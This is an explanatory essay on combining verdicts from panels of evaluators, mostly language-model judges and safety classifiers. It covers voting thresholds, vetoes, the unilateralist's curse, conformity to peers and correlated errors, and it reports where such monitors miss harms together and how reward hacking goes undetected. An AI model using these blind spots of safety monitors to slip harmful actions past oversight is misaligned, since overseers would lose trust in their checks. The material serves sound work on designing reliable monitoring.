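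An evaluator's record should also come from cases where evaluators disagreed. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle risk, found that its five judges were right on 97.7% of the samples where they were unanimous. When only a majority agreed, individual judges were right 44.3% to 60.7% of the time. The best judge at detecting a risk wasn't the best at deciding whether an action was safe, so a single reliability figure for each judge would be misleading.

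Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa propose a weighted median that gives more weight to evaluators who have agreed more with human judgments. The result is the score at which the weights, added up from the lowest score, pass half the total. If Panel A's dissenter had 40% of the weight and the others 15% each, the result would be +1. It would jump to −6 once the dissenter's weight passed 50%. So a good track record has little effect on the result until one evaluator outweighs all the others together.

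If a report of harm disappears when the evaluator is asked again, it was probably a slip. Slips are common in some models. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on a benchmark of chatbot conversations. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran each question 50 times and found diminishing returns beyond about 20 runs.

A judge giving the same answer when asked again is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a judge that gave identical scores on all three runs for 94% of items, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Such a judge will repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct warning. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that model judges of essays were consistently wrong, each in its own direction, so repeating the question only "sharpens a biased estimate".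 If a panel asks again only the dissenters who reported harm, the number of harm reports can only fall, so it should also ask again the judges who supported the action.

**Checking the reason.** If a dissenter claims that an older chart lists an allergy, the panel can open the chart. This is the only one of the three checks that uses what the dissenter knows, and it can expose faults that the scores don't show. In one of Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's examples, Nemotron-30B gave an answer a plausible harm score of 0.60 but copied the instruction to write a reason instead of giving one. The answer had correctly diagnosed a textbook case of typhoid fever. Four jurors scored it between 0.50 and 0.70 for misinformation, while the lone dissenter, the model that had written the answer, scored it 0.30. A panel that discounted the dissenter as an outlier or an interested party would probably have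 kept the false alarm.

Even when evaluators talk to each other, they can end up counting votes instead of doing this kind of checking. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases in which AI agents discussed a medical question. In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence, and in 5% the group suppressed a correct minority view.

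*Reasoning Jury* (2026) shows that a panel can lose many valid findings by requiring agreement before it examines a claim. Its panels of models searched step-by-step reasoning for defects. Majority voting kept only 38–63% of the real defects, because the models seldom pointed to exactly the same step. Collecting every reported defect preserved most of the benefit of having a panel. Letting the models deliberate over the reports did better than collecting them all in four of six panels, but worse in the other two.

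Checking a claim against a record can mislead when the record is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) asked model judges whether cited documents were still in force and gave them a publisher's record with some replacements missing. The judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than when they had only the texts, usually without mentioning any problem. Labelling the record as incomplete restored most of the lost detections for three of the four judges, but their false alarms returned as well. Similarly, someone who checks the allergy claim against the newer chart will find no mention of the allergy and dismiss a correct warning.

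*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that listed evidence against a verdict and gave that verdict anyway. A panel should therefore also check the reasons behind the favourable scores.

### Trimming only the favourable scores

When no such check is possible, a panel worried about missing harms can trim only the most favourable scores (the highest signed scores or the lowest probabilities of harm) and average the rest. This removes the influence of an overenthusiastic evaluator and keeps every report of harm, unless the panel trims so many scores that it drops some of those reports too.

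Dropping the highest score biases the result towards harm, even if every evaluator is sound, because the highest score tends to have a positive error. The last column of the table gives the size of this bias, in standard deviations of a single score, for five evaluators with independent, normally distributed errors.

| Favourable scores dropped | Panel A | Panel B | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 | 20.8% | 0 |
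| 1 | −0.25 | 25.5% | −0.29 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 33.3% | −0.55 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 47.5% | −0.83 |
| 4 | −6.0 | 90% | −1.16 |

Dropping the top score is enough to stop Panel A's action, but it also causes more false alarms. If an action is truly worth +1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of five scores wrongly stops it about 1% of the time. The mean without the top score wrongly stops it about 6% of the time, compared with 58% for a single-evaluator veto.

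Adding evaluators doesn't remove the bias if the panel always drops the same share. Dropping the top 20% produces a bias of −0.29 standard deviations with five evaluators, −0.33 with twenty and about −0.35 with very many. A panel of five could compensate by lowering its threshold from zero to −0.29 standard deviations, but it would have to know how noisy its evaluators are. If the standard deviation were 1, Panel A's −0.25 would be above the lower threshold and the action would go ahead.

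If every evaluator scores an action above zero, one-sided trimming also gives it a score above zero, which some cautious rules do not. However, it is more sensitive than the ordinary mean to mistaken reports of harm, such as a parsing failure recorded as the worst possible score. When four evaluators give +2, a fifth must score below −8 to make the ordinary mean negative, but a score below −6 is enough once trimming removes one of the +2s.

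## Votes, vetoes and how many harm reports should stop an action

A panel can ask each evaluator whether the action is harmful and count the answers instead of combining scores. Under a k-of-n rule, the panel stops the action if at least k of its n evaluators report harm. With k = 1, every evaluator has a veto. In a panel of five, k = 3 is a majority vote, which gives the same decisions as checking the sign of the median score.

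Suppose each evaluator reports harm for a share d of harmful actions and a share f of harmless ones, and the evaluators err independently. The number of reports then follows a binomial distribution:

missed harm = sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of (n choose j) × d^j × (1 − d)^(n − j)

false alarm = sum, for j from k to n, of (n choose j) × f^j × (1 − f)^(n − j)

Here "n choose j" is the number of ways to pick j evaluators out of n. For five evaluators who each catch 70% of harms and wrongly flag 10% of harmless actions, the formulas give:

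| Reports needed (k) | Missed harm | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 41% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 47.2% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 0.001% |

If any one of the five evaluators can veto an action, a harmful action gets through only if all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. But the veto also blocks 41% of harmless actions, since the probability that no evaluator flags a harmless action is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To keep the veto's false alarms below 5%, each evaluator would have to flag no more than about 1% of harmless actions.

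Counting votes doesn't help by itself. Across the five possible values of k, the number of harm reports needed to stop an action, the missed-harm rates average 30% and the false-alarm rates average 10%, the same as for one evaluator acting alone. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that the averages always match in this way. Some value of k is therefore at least as good as picking an evaluator at random, but a badly chosen k can be much worse.

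Real evaluators also share some mistakes, which makes every row of the table less reliable. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) considers five checks that each catch 70% of errors, applied to outputs of which half are wrong. If the checks are independent, 99.8% of the outputs that pass all five are right. With a correlation of 0.3, by the paper's calculation, the figure falls to 95.3%.

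### Choosing k

The best k depends on how strong the evidence from each vote is, how common harmful actions are and how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. In the example, a report of harm is seven times as likely if the action is harmful (70% compared with 10%), so it multiplies the odds of harm by 7. A vote of "not harmful" is a third as likely if the action is harmful (30% compared with 90%), so it divides the odds by 3. If a share b of all actions are harmful and j of the five evaluators report harm, then

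odds of harm = b/(1 − b) × 7^j × (1/3)^(5 − j)

Let R be the cost of a missed harm divided by the cost of a false alarm. Stopping the action is cheaper on average if the odds of harm multiplied by R exceed 1. If 5% of actions are harmful, the results are:

| Harm reports out of five | Chance that the action is harmful | Stop if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 4,617 |
| 1 | 0.45% | 220 |
| 2 | 8.7% | 10.5 |
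| 3 | 67% | 0.5 |

Stopping an action after two harm reports (k = 2) is best when a missed harm is between 10.5 and 220 times as bad as a false alarm. A majority vote is best only if a missed harm is between half as bad and 10.5 times as bad, which is a strange assumption for serious harms. If a missed harm is more than 4,617 times as bad, the panel should stop every action without voting, because the risk is too high even when all five evaluators vote "not harmful".

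The next table shows the total cost per 1,000 actions, counting each false alarm as 1.

| R | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 391 | 108 | 171 |
| 200 | 413 | 385 | 1,639 |
| 1,000 | 511 | 1,616 | 8,162 |

A panel that can't tell whether R is 200 or 1,000 should choose a veto over k = 2, because the veto's loss is only 28 higher at R = 200 but 1,105 lower at R = 1,000.

When harmful actions are rarer, more harm reports should be required to stop an action. If only 1% of actions are harmful, the best k rises from 2 to 3 at R = 20, and from 1 to 2 at R = 1,000.

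A larger panel also needs a larger k. With twenty such evaluators, requiring two reports would stop 61% of harmless actions. Li and Hai prove that if k stays fixed, a large enough panel stops nearly every action, unless the evaluators' errors are perfectly correlated. For twenty evaluators and a 5% base rate, the best k is 8 at R = 20 and 6 at R = 1,000. As the panel grows further, the best k approaches 36% of the votes whatever R is, because the evidence from so many independent votes outweighs the effect of R. The figure is below 50% because these evaluators miss harms more often than they raise false alarms.

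Li and Hai also prove that giving missed harms more weight never increases the number of harm reports a panel should require to stop an action, even if the evaluators differ in accuracy or share errors. Their k counts approvals, so giving missed harms more weight never lowers it.

In a test of the method, 28 language models voted to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model's error rates on half of the items were used to choose the voting threshold, k, for the other half. The loss was the percentage of good items rejected plus a weighted percentage of bad items approved. It was 60.3 under majority voting, 52.5 with the chosen thresholds and 50.8 when the method also allowed for shared errors. The tasks didn't involve judging harm, and the weight on bad approvals ranged only from a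 quarter to four. The benefit could be larger where missing a harm is much worse than blocking a good action, since majority voting is then further from the best rule.

### Evaluators of unequal accuracy

When evaluators differ in accuracy, the panel can multiply the odds of harm by dᵢ/fᵢ if evaluator i reports harm and by (1 − dᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ) if evaluator i votes "not harmful". The earlier rule for evaluators of known accuracy is the special case in which each evaluator is equally accurate on harmful and harmless actions. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits that rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), who expressed it as a weighted vote in which an evaluator with accuracy p has weight log(p/(1 − p)).

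An evaluator's reports and approvals can differ in how strong they are as evidence. Suppose an evaluator reports 20% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. A report from them multiplies the odds of harm by 20, but an approval reduces the odds by only 19%. The panel should take this evaluator's reports very seriously and mostly ignore their approvals.

Suppose one of the five evaluators in the earlier example is a specialist who catches 95% of harms and flags only 1% of harmless actions. With a 5% base rate and R = 20, the best rule is to stop the action if the specialist reports harm or at least three of the other four do. This rule misses 1.7% of harms and raises false alarms on 1.4% of harmless actions. Counting all five evaluators' reports equally with k = 2 misses 1.2% of harms but raises false alarms on 5.5% of harmless actions, so its expected loss is about twice as high.

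The detection rates should also be specific to the kind of harm at issue. In the earlier example, only one of the five doctors had read the chart that listed the patient's allergy. If all five were ordinary evaluators who catch 70% of harms, the four approvals would divide the odds of harm by 81, and the lone warning would leave a 0.45% chance of harm. But doctors who haven't seen the chart are no more likely to object when the allergy is real, so their approvals shouldn't change the odds. The lone warning then leaves a 27% chance of harm, which is enough to stop the treatment if R is above 2.7. A panel can therefore let an informed dissenter stop an action without giving everyone a veto, provided it knows which evaluators had the relevant information.

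Sometimes a panel knows only how its evaluators rank in accuracy. For this case, *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2021) proposes counting votes from the most accurate evaluator downwards and choosing the verdict that had the larger lead at any point in the count. If the two most accurate of five evaluators report harm and the other three don't, "harmful" leads by two after the second vote, while "harmless" leads by only one at the end. The panel therefore stops the action, although a majority vote would have allowed it.

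This rule minimizes the worst-case ratio of the rejected verdict's likelihood to the chosen verdict's, over all accuracies consistent with the ranking. Another worst-case criterion, which picks the verdict whose lowest possible likelihood is higher, gives the majority vote. Neither criterion treats a missed harm as worse than a false alarm. Under either rule, even the best evaluator in a panel of five can't stop an action alone.

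### The unilateralist's curse

Often there is no vote, because each person can act without the others' consent. A group of scientists may mostly oppose publishing a dangerous discovery, but any member who disagrees can mention it at a conference. The action goes ahead unless everyone judges it harmful, as in a panel with k = n.

Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting bias towards action the "unilateralist's curse". One of their real examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one person who thought they would do little harm.

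The earlier model of independent errors comes from their analysis of this problem. N agents all want to do what is best for everyone, and each acts if their estimate of the action's value is positive. If V is the true value and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, an agent correctly declines a harmful action with probability F(−V). The probability that at least one agent wrongly goes ahead is

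1 − F(−V)^N

If the action's true value V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time, but with four agents the probability that at least one does is about 50%. The group errs even though no agent is selfish or biased towards acting, because the agent with the highest estimate determines whether the action happens, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

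Auction bidders have the same problem, called the winner's curse. The highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value, so careful bidders bid less than their own estimate. Similarly, an agent who can act alone should consider what it would mean if no one else were in favour, since that is when the agent's decision makes a difference.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, give a formula for how cautious to be. If every agent acts only when their estimate is above a threshold T, the best T maximizes

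∫ V × P(V) × [1 − (1 − F(V − T))^N] dV

where P(V) is the prior probability density of each true value, and the square brackets contain the chance that at least one agent acts. If true values and errors both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0 for one agent, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

Bostrom and colleagues compare the average payoffs of six strategies for five agents. Their model implies the following error rates when errors have a standard deviation of 1:

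| Strategy | Action worth −1 goes ahead | Action worth +1 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent acts on any positive estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| Each agent acts only on an estimate above the best threshold, about 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| The tallest agent decides for everyone | 16% | 16% |
| The agents take a majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| The agents share all their information | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| The agents know the true value | 0% | 0% |

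Letting the tallest agent decide is deliberately arbitrary, but it removes the bias because height is unrelated to optimism. Majority voting does nearly as well as sharing all information. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents who can't communicate should each guess how a majority would vote and act accordingly. They leave open who should have a vote. If three agents can carry out a project that affects millions of people, a two-to-one vote among them would leave out almost everyone with something to lose.

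### When anyone can block a good action

The same model applies with the signs reversed if any member can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he stayed in the underworld. They also mention the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who can each veto a resolution.

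If any one of five evaluators can veto an action, the error rates in the first row of the table swap, so an action worth +1 has the 58% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier.

In a panel of four where anyone can block an action, each member should veto only if their own estimate is below −1, rather than whenever it is negative. This reduces the chance of blocking an action worth +1 from 50% to 9%, but raises the chance of allowing one worth −1 from 0.06% to 6%. Panels can therefore reduce mistaken vetoes without requiring a second report, by asking evaluators to veto only when they expect substantial harm. Panel A's −6 would still stop the action, but an estimate of −0.5 wouldn't.

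These thresholds assume that large harms are no more common than equally large benefits. That assumption fails for an action that might start a pandemic. As the earlier calculation showed, an ordinary veto is the best rule when R is large enough, even though it blocks many good actions.

The main objection to restraining unilateral action is that dissidents who acted against the wishes of their contemporaries brought about much of what people now consider progress, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

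Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones. They also suggest that a vote that included outsiders might have favoured the leak. Even if unilateral action has done more good than harm overall, this may be because past societies were too deferential, so the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independence. They think deference has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, which would make the curse more dangerous there now.

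The reply about outsiders is the weakest. If we can choose the voters after learning how things turned out, we can use the principle to justify almost any dissenter we admire. A better reply is that the Ellsberg case may not fit the model, because the model assumes that everyone is trying to judge the common good, but some of the people who kept quiet had reputations to protect.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Later checks make a missed harm less damaging, so under the earlier formula it should take more reports to stop an action. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and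 new technologies, where later checks are weak or absent.

### A minority veto for agreeable judges

The best k, the number of harm reports required to stop an action, can be far below half the evaluators when they seldom object, which is common among language-model judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback that AI models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of those models, and about 7.5% of it was invalid, for example because it suggested an incorrect change or referred to code that didn't exist. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, and most rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

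Suppose fourteen independent judges each catch 25% of invalid outputs and wrongly reject 4% of valid ones. If 7.5% of outputs are invalid, and accepting an invalid output is as bad as rejecting a valid one, the formula gives a threshold of k = 3 objections. A majority vote would require at least seven, which these judges would almost never produce.

Jain and colleagues found a similar result by trying different thresholds. Their best rule rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid. They measured each rule by its maximum error, the largest gap for any of the six models between the estimated and true percentages of valid feedback. After they repaired badly formatted replies, this error was 2.8 percentage points for the four-vote veto and 4.8 for majority voting.

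A veto can have a small maximum error and still let most invalid outputs through. This one caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and it rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, it would miss about 52 invalid ones and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones. These errors nearly cancel in an estimate of the percentage that is valid, but students would still receive the invalid feedback that the veto missed.

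Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging alone, rejected more of the invalid feedback than the four-vote veto did (53.5%), but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. At the same 7.5% rate of invalid feedback, it would be a better choice than the veto if a missed error were more than about six times as harmful as a false alarm. Lowering the veto's threshold would also catch more errors, but the 14 judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid feedback, and no way of counting their votes could have caught those errors.

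Choosing four votes as the threshold also required human labels. Jain and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on the same six models they used to report its error, so it may do worse on others. With labels for five models, they could instead estimate each judge's error rates and correct for them, which reduced the maximum error on the sixth to 1.2 points. This corrects the overall percentage but doesn't identify which outputs are invalid. It can still supply the base rate a panel needs to choose k. Raw approval rates can badly distort that base rate. If a judge accepts 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones, and approves 90% overall, only 71% of the outputs are valid.

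Missing replies affected the veto less than majority voting. Before the repairs, when 9.7% of the judgments were unusable, majority voting had a maximum error of 14.8 points, while the veto's results hardly changed. If all 14 judges vote, "reject after four objections" and "accept after eleven approvals" are the same rule. If some don't reply, the missing replies count as approvals under the first rule and as objections under the second.

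### Tests on AI outputs and safety labels

Stricter vetoes can block more good actions in practice too. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) had panels of one to six models review 492 database queries written by AI, and accepted a query only if every judge called it correct. The verdicts were checked by running the queries on ten databases. Some single judges accepted more than 60% of the wrong queries. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more of the correct ones. The results depended on which models were on a panel as well as how many there were. The study didn't compare the veto with other values of k.

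A veto can prevent an error only if at least one judge objects. *Cherry-pick Override* examined 27 claims with conflicting evidence on which a majority of three judges had wrongly chosen a side. On 13 of them, one judge had flagged the conflict but was outvoted. On the other 14, all three judges had made the same mistake, so a veto would not have helped.

The counting rule can also change how safe a model appears. In testing a method for restoring safety behaviour in language models, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared several rules for combining three judges' votes into one label. One rule gave a response the desirable label if any judge did, so a response failed only if all three judges objected. For models with 1–2 billion parameters, this rule made the method look more effective than majority voting did. The paper's main results use majority voting.

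*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested a panel of six open-weight models that labelled items from six safety datasets as safe or unsafe. The panel flagged an item if at least four models labelled it unsafe. Each model judged every item alone and then again after seeing a message about six fictional peers. In one version the peers abstained, and in another they all gave the wrong answer.

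| | Average model | Panel of six |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| False alarms, peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| False alarms, peers are wrong | 87.5% | 100% |
| Missed harms, peers abstain | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Missed harms, peers are wrong | 22.1% | 7.7% |

Voting reduced both kinds of error when the peers abstained, but it increased false alarms when the peers wrongly called harmless items unsafe. This follows from the binomial formula. If most evaluators are likely to flag a harmless item, a majority is even more likely to. Four of the six models nearly always followed a push towards "unsafe", and four votes were enough to flag an item.

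Across three of the datasets, the models switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time when the peers favoured it, but to "safe" only 17% of the time when the peers favoured that. The panel therefore missed few harms even when the peers were wrong. Hu and Qu also tested four OpenAI models, whose susceptibility to peers varied widely. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed every correct "safe" verdict to "unsafe", while GPT-4.1 mini changed only 8–20%.

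These results make it risky to choose k using error rates measured when evaluators worked alone. Even the message about abstaining peers raised the average model's false-alarm rate by 20 percentage points. If a panel lets evaluators see each other's comments or a shared summary before voting, it should measure their error rates under those conditions. Alternatively, it can collect the votes before sharing this material.

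## Errors that evaluators share

Evaluators who learned from similar material or read the same incomplete record can make the same mistakes, even if they never see each other's votes. Adding evaluators then helps less than it would under formulas that assume independent errors.

Suppose J evaluators score an action. Each one's error has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and the errors of any two evaluators have an average correlation of r. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² and, counting each pair in both orders, J(J − 1) covariances that average rσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by J, and so divides its variance by J²:

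variance of the mean error = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)rσ²] / J² = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)r] / J

Independent evaluators have r = 0, which gives σ²/J. A correlated panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller independent panel, whose size is

effective number of votes = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

Nine evaluators whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.39 are equivalent to 9/4.12, or about 2.2, independent evaluators. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/r, so even a thousand such evaluators would be equivalent to less than 2.6 independent ones.

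In the earlier example, an action is truly worth +1 and evaluators' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the mean of five scores wrongly falls below zero about 1% of the time. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.39, this happens 8% of the time, and adding evaluators cannot bring the rate below 5.5%. The mean score for an action worth −1 is wrongly above zero equally often.

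### Nine judges, about two votes

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli tested nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they picked the better explanation of a short story. Each item in these three datasets has labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. In RewardBench, the models chose the better of two AI responses.

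| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best single judge roughly matched the nine-judge panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

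More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and also the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. The largest gain was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, but on MNLI it did worse than a plain majority vote. Weights that allow for correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

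Some of these shared errors may not be errors, since human annotators also disagreed about many of the items. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where annotators disagreed most. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

The best single judge doesn't always outperform a panel, and finding out which judge is best requires correct labels. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to label e-commerce data, had 21 judge configurations that were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every one of them.

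Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Kohli's most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Newer models can make even more similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench and 300 from a safety dataset. The ten open-weight judges in the table are five models with two prompts each.

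| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, RewardBench | Effective votes, safety | Majority accuracy, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 3.8 | 60.3% | 3.0 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The effective number of votes measures how much the judges duplicate each other, not how accurate they are. On RewardBench, three frontier judges equivalent to 1.4 independent votes were far more accurate than ten weaker judges equivalent to 3.8. But on the safety data, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best.

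Choosing panel members for their differences may help more than enlarging the panel. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two votes by Kohli's measure. They then replaced up to two members in panels of the five or seven most accurate judges. This raised a measure of diversity by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points, even though the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate but largely duplicated the others.

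The formula requires the correlation between judges' errors, not between their scores. Acharya and colleagues use correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between their 13 judges to estimate that no panel of this kind could be worth more than 1.4 to 2.0 independent judges. But the scores of two perfectly accurate judges would have a correlation of 1 even though neither made any errors, so these correlations probably overstate how much the judges' errors overlap.

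### Why agreement can't rule out a shared error

Disagreement between evaluators is an obvious warning sign, but it reveals only some of their errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each evaluator's error into a shared part c, which is the same for everyone, and an individual part u. If the parts are independent, then

variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

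expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the evaluators' scores and their mean. It depends only on the evaluators' individual errors. Averaging the scores reduces those errors but not the error the evaluators share.

Two panels of five evaluators can differ in how much error their members share, even if every member has an error variance of 1. If the shared part accounts for 0.8 of that variance in the first panel, the expected disagreement is 0.16 and the mean has an error variance of 0.84. If it accounts for 0.2 in the second, the expected disagreement is 0.64 and the mean has an error variance of 0.36. The second panel is expected to disagree four times as much, but its mean has less than half the error variance.

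Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared part of evaluators' errors. Suppose five evaluators all give an action +2. The action might be worth +2, in which case they are all correct, or it might be worth −6, in which case they all overrate it by 8. Any statistic calculated from the scores would be the same in both cases. The same problem arises for any set of true values and errors, because adding an amount to an action's true value and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves the scores unchanged.

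The panel needs outside evidence to detect a shared error, such as a test result, a later outcome or a trusted label. A second opinion from another model is weaker evidence because that model also makes errors. If it underrates an action, every member of the panel will seem to have overrated it, which looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside references would solve this problem if their errors were independent of each other and of the panel's. This independence is hard to achieve with models. The two they tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

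Disagreement is still a useful sign of error. When Kohli's judges were unanimous on MNLI, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. But reviewing only the split votes would have missed 29 of the panel's 280 mistakes. If the judges' errors had been independent, there would have been almost no unanimous mistakes.

Low measured correlation can be misleading too. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on items where judges that tended to favour one answer position had backed the wrong response. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell and the apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority was wrong more often.

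### Harms that no evaluator sees

A shared blind spot weakens the single-evaluator veto most, though that rule seems safest. In the earlier panel of five, each evaluator caught 70% of harms. Suppose 10% of harms are of a kind no evaluator flags. To still catch 70% of harms overall, each evaluator must catch 78% of the rest. The veto then misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22⁵ of all harms, or just over 10%.

| Reports needed to stop the action | Missed harm, independent errors | Missed harm, 10% invisible | False alarm |
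|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 10.0% | 41% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 10.9% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 16.9% | 0.9% |

The majority vote's results hardly change, but the veto now misses about 40 times as many harms. Adding evaluators with the same blind spot makes the veto block more harmless actions without catching the harms they all miss. With twenty such evaluators, the veto would still miss 10% of harms and would block 88% of harmless actions.

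With independent errors and a 5% base rate of harm, a veto was the best rule if a missed harm was between 220 and 4,617 times as bad as a false alarm, but with the blind spot it is never the best rule. Requiring two reports is better than a veto until a missed harm is 160 times as bad as a false alarm, and beyond that it is better to stop every action. After unanimous approval, the chance of harm is 0.9% instead of 0.02%, and almost all of it comes from harms the panel can't detect.

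The 10% floor assumes that evaluators never flag these harms, even by accident. If evaluators flagged them as often as they flag harmless actions, the veto would stop 41% of these harms by chance. Even then, the veto would be the best rule only if a missed harm were between about 145 and 188 times as bad as a false alarm.

Correlations between pairs of evaluators don't determine what share of harms the whole panel misses. Suppose three evaluators each miss half of all harms. In one panel, either exactly two evaluators or none miss each harm, with all four possible combinations equally likely. In another, either exactly one evaluator or all three miss each harm, and the four combinations are again equally likely. In both panels, any two evaluators' errors are uncorrelated, so the formula gives three effective votes. But if any one evaluator can veto an action, the first panel catches every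 harm and the second misses 25%.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result and measures how often whole groups of models fail together. On 330 maths problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. When models answered 79 science questions in their own words, all of them failed on 10, but at least one model answered each multiple-choice version correctly. These tests didn't involve judging harm, but they suggest that anyone using a panel should measure its joint failures directly.

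Estimating how often all the evaluators miss the same harm takes many labelled examples. If at least one evaluator catches each of 300 known harms, we can be 95% confident that the panel as a whole misses less than 1% of similar harms. This estimate doesn't cover harms that nobody has ever noticed, because they won't be in the test set.

There is some direct evidence that evaluators miss the same harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that gives the probability that a response is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Two other safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, confidently missed 15 and 16 of those 30. Llama-Guard-3 would have missed only about 3 if its errors were independent of Jev's.

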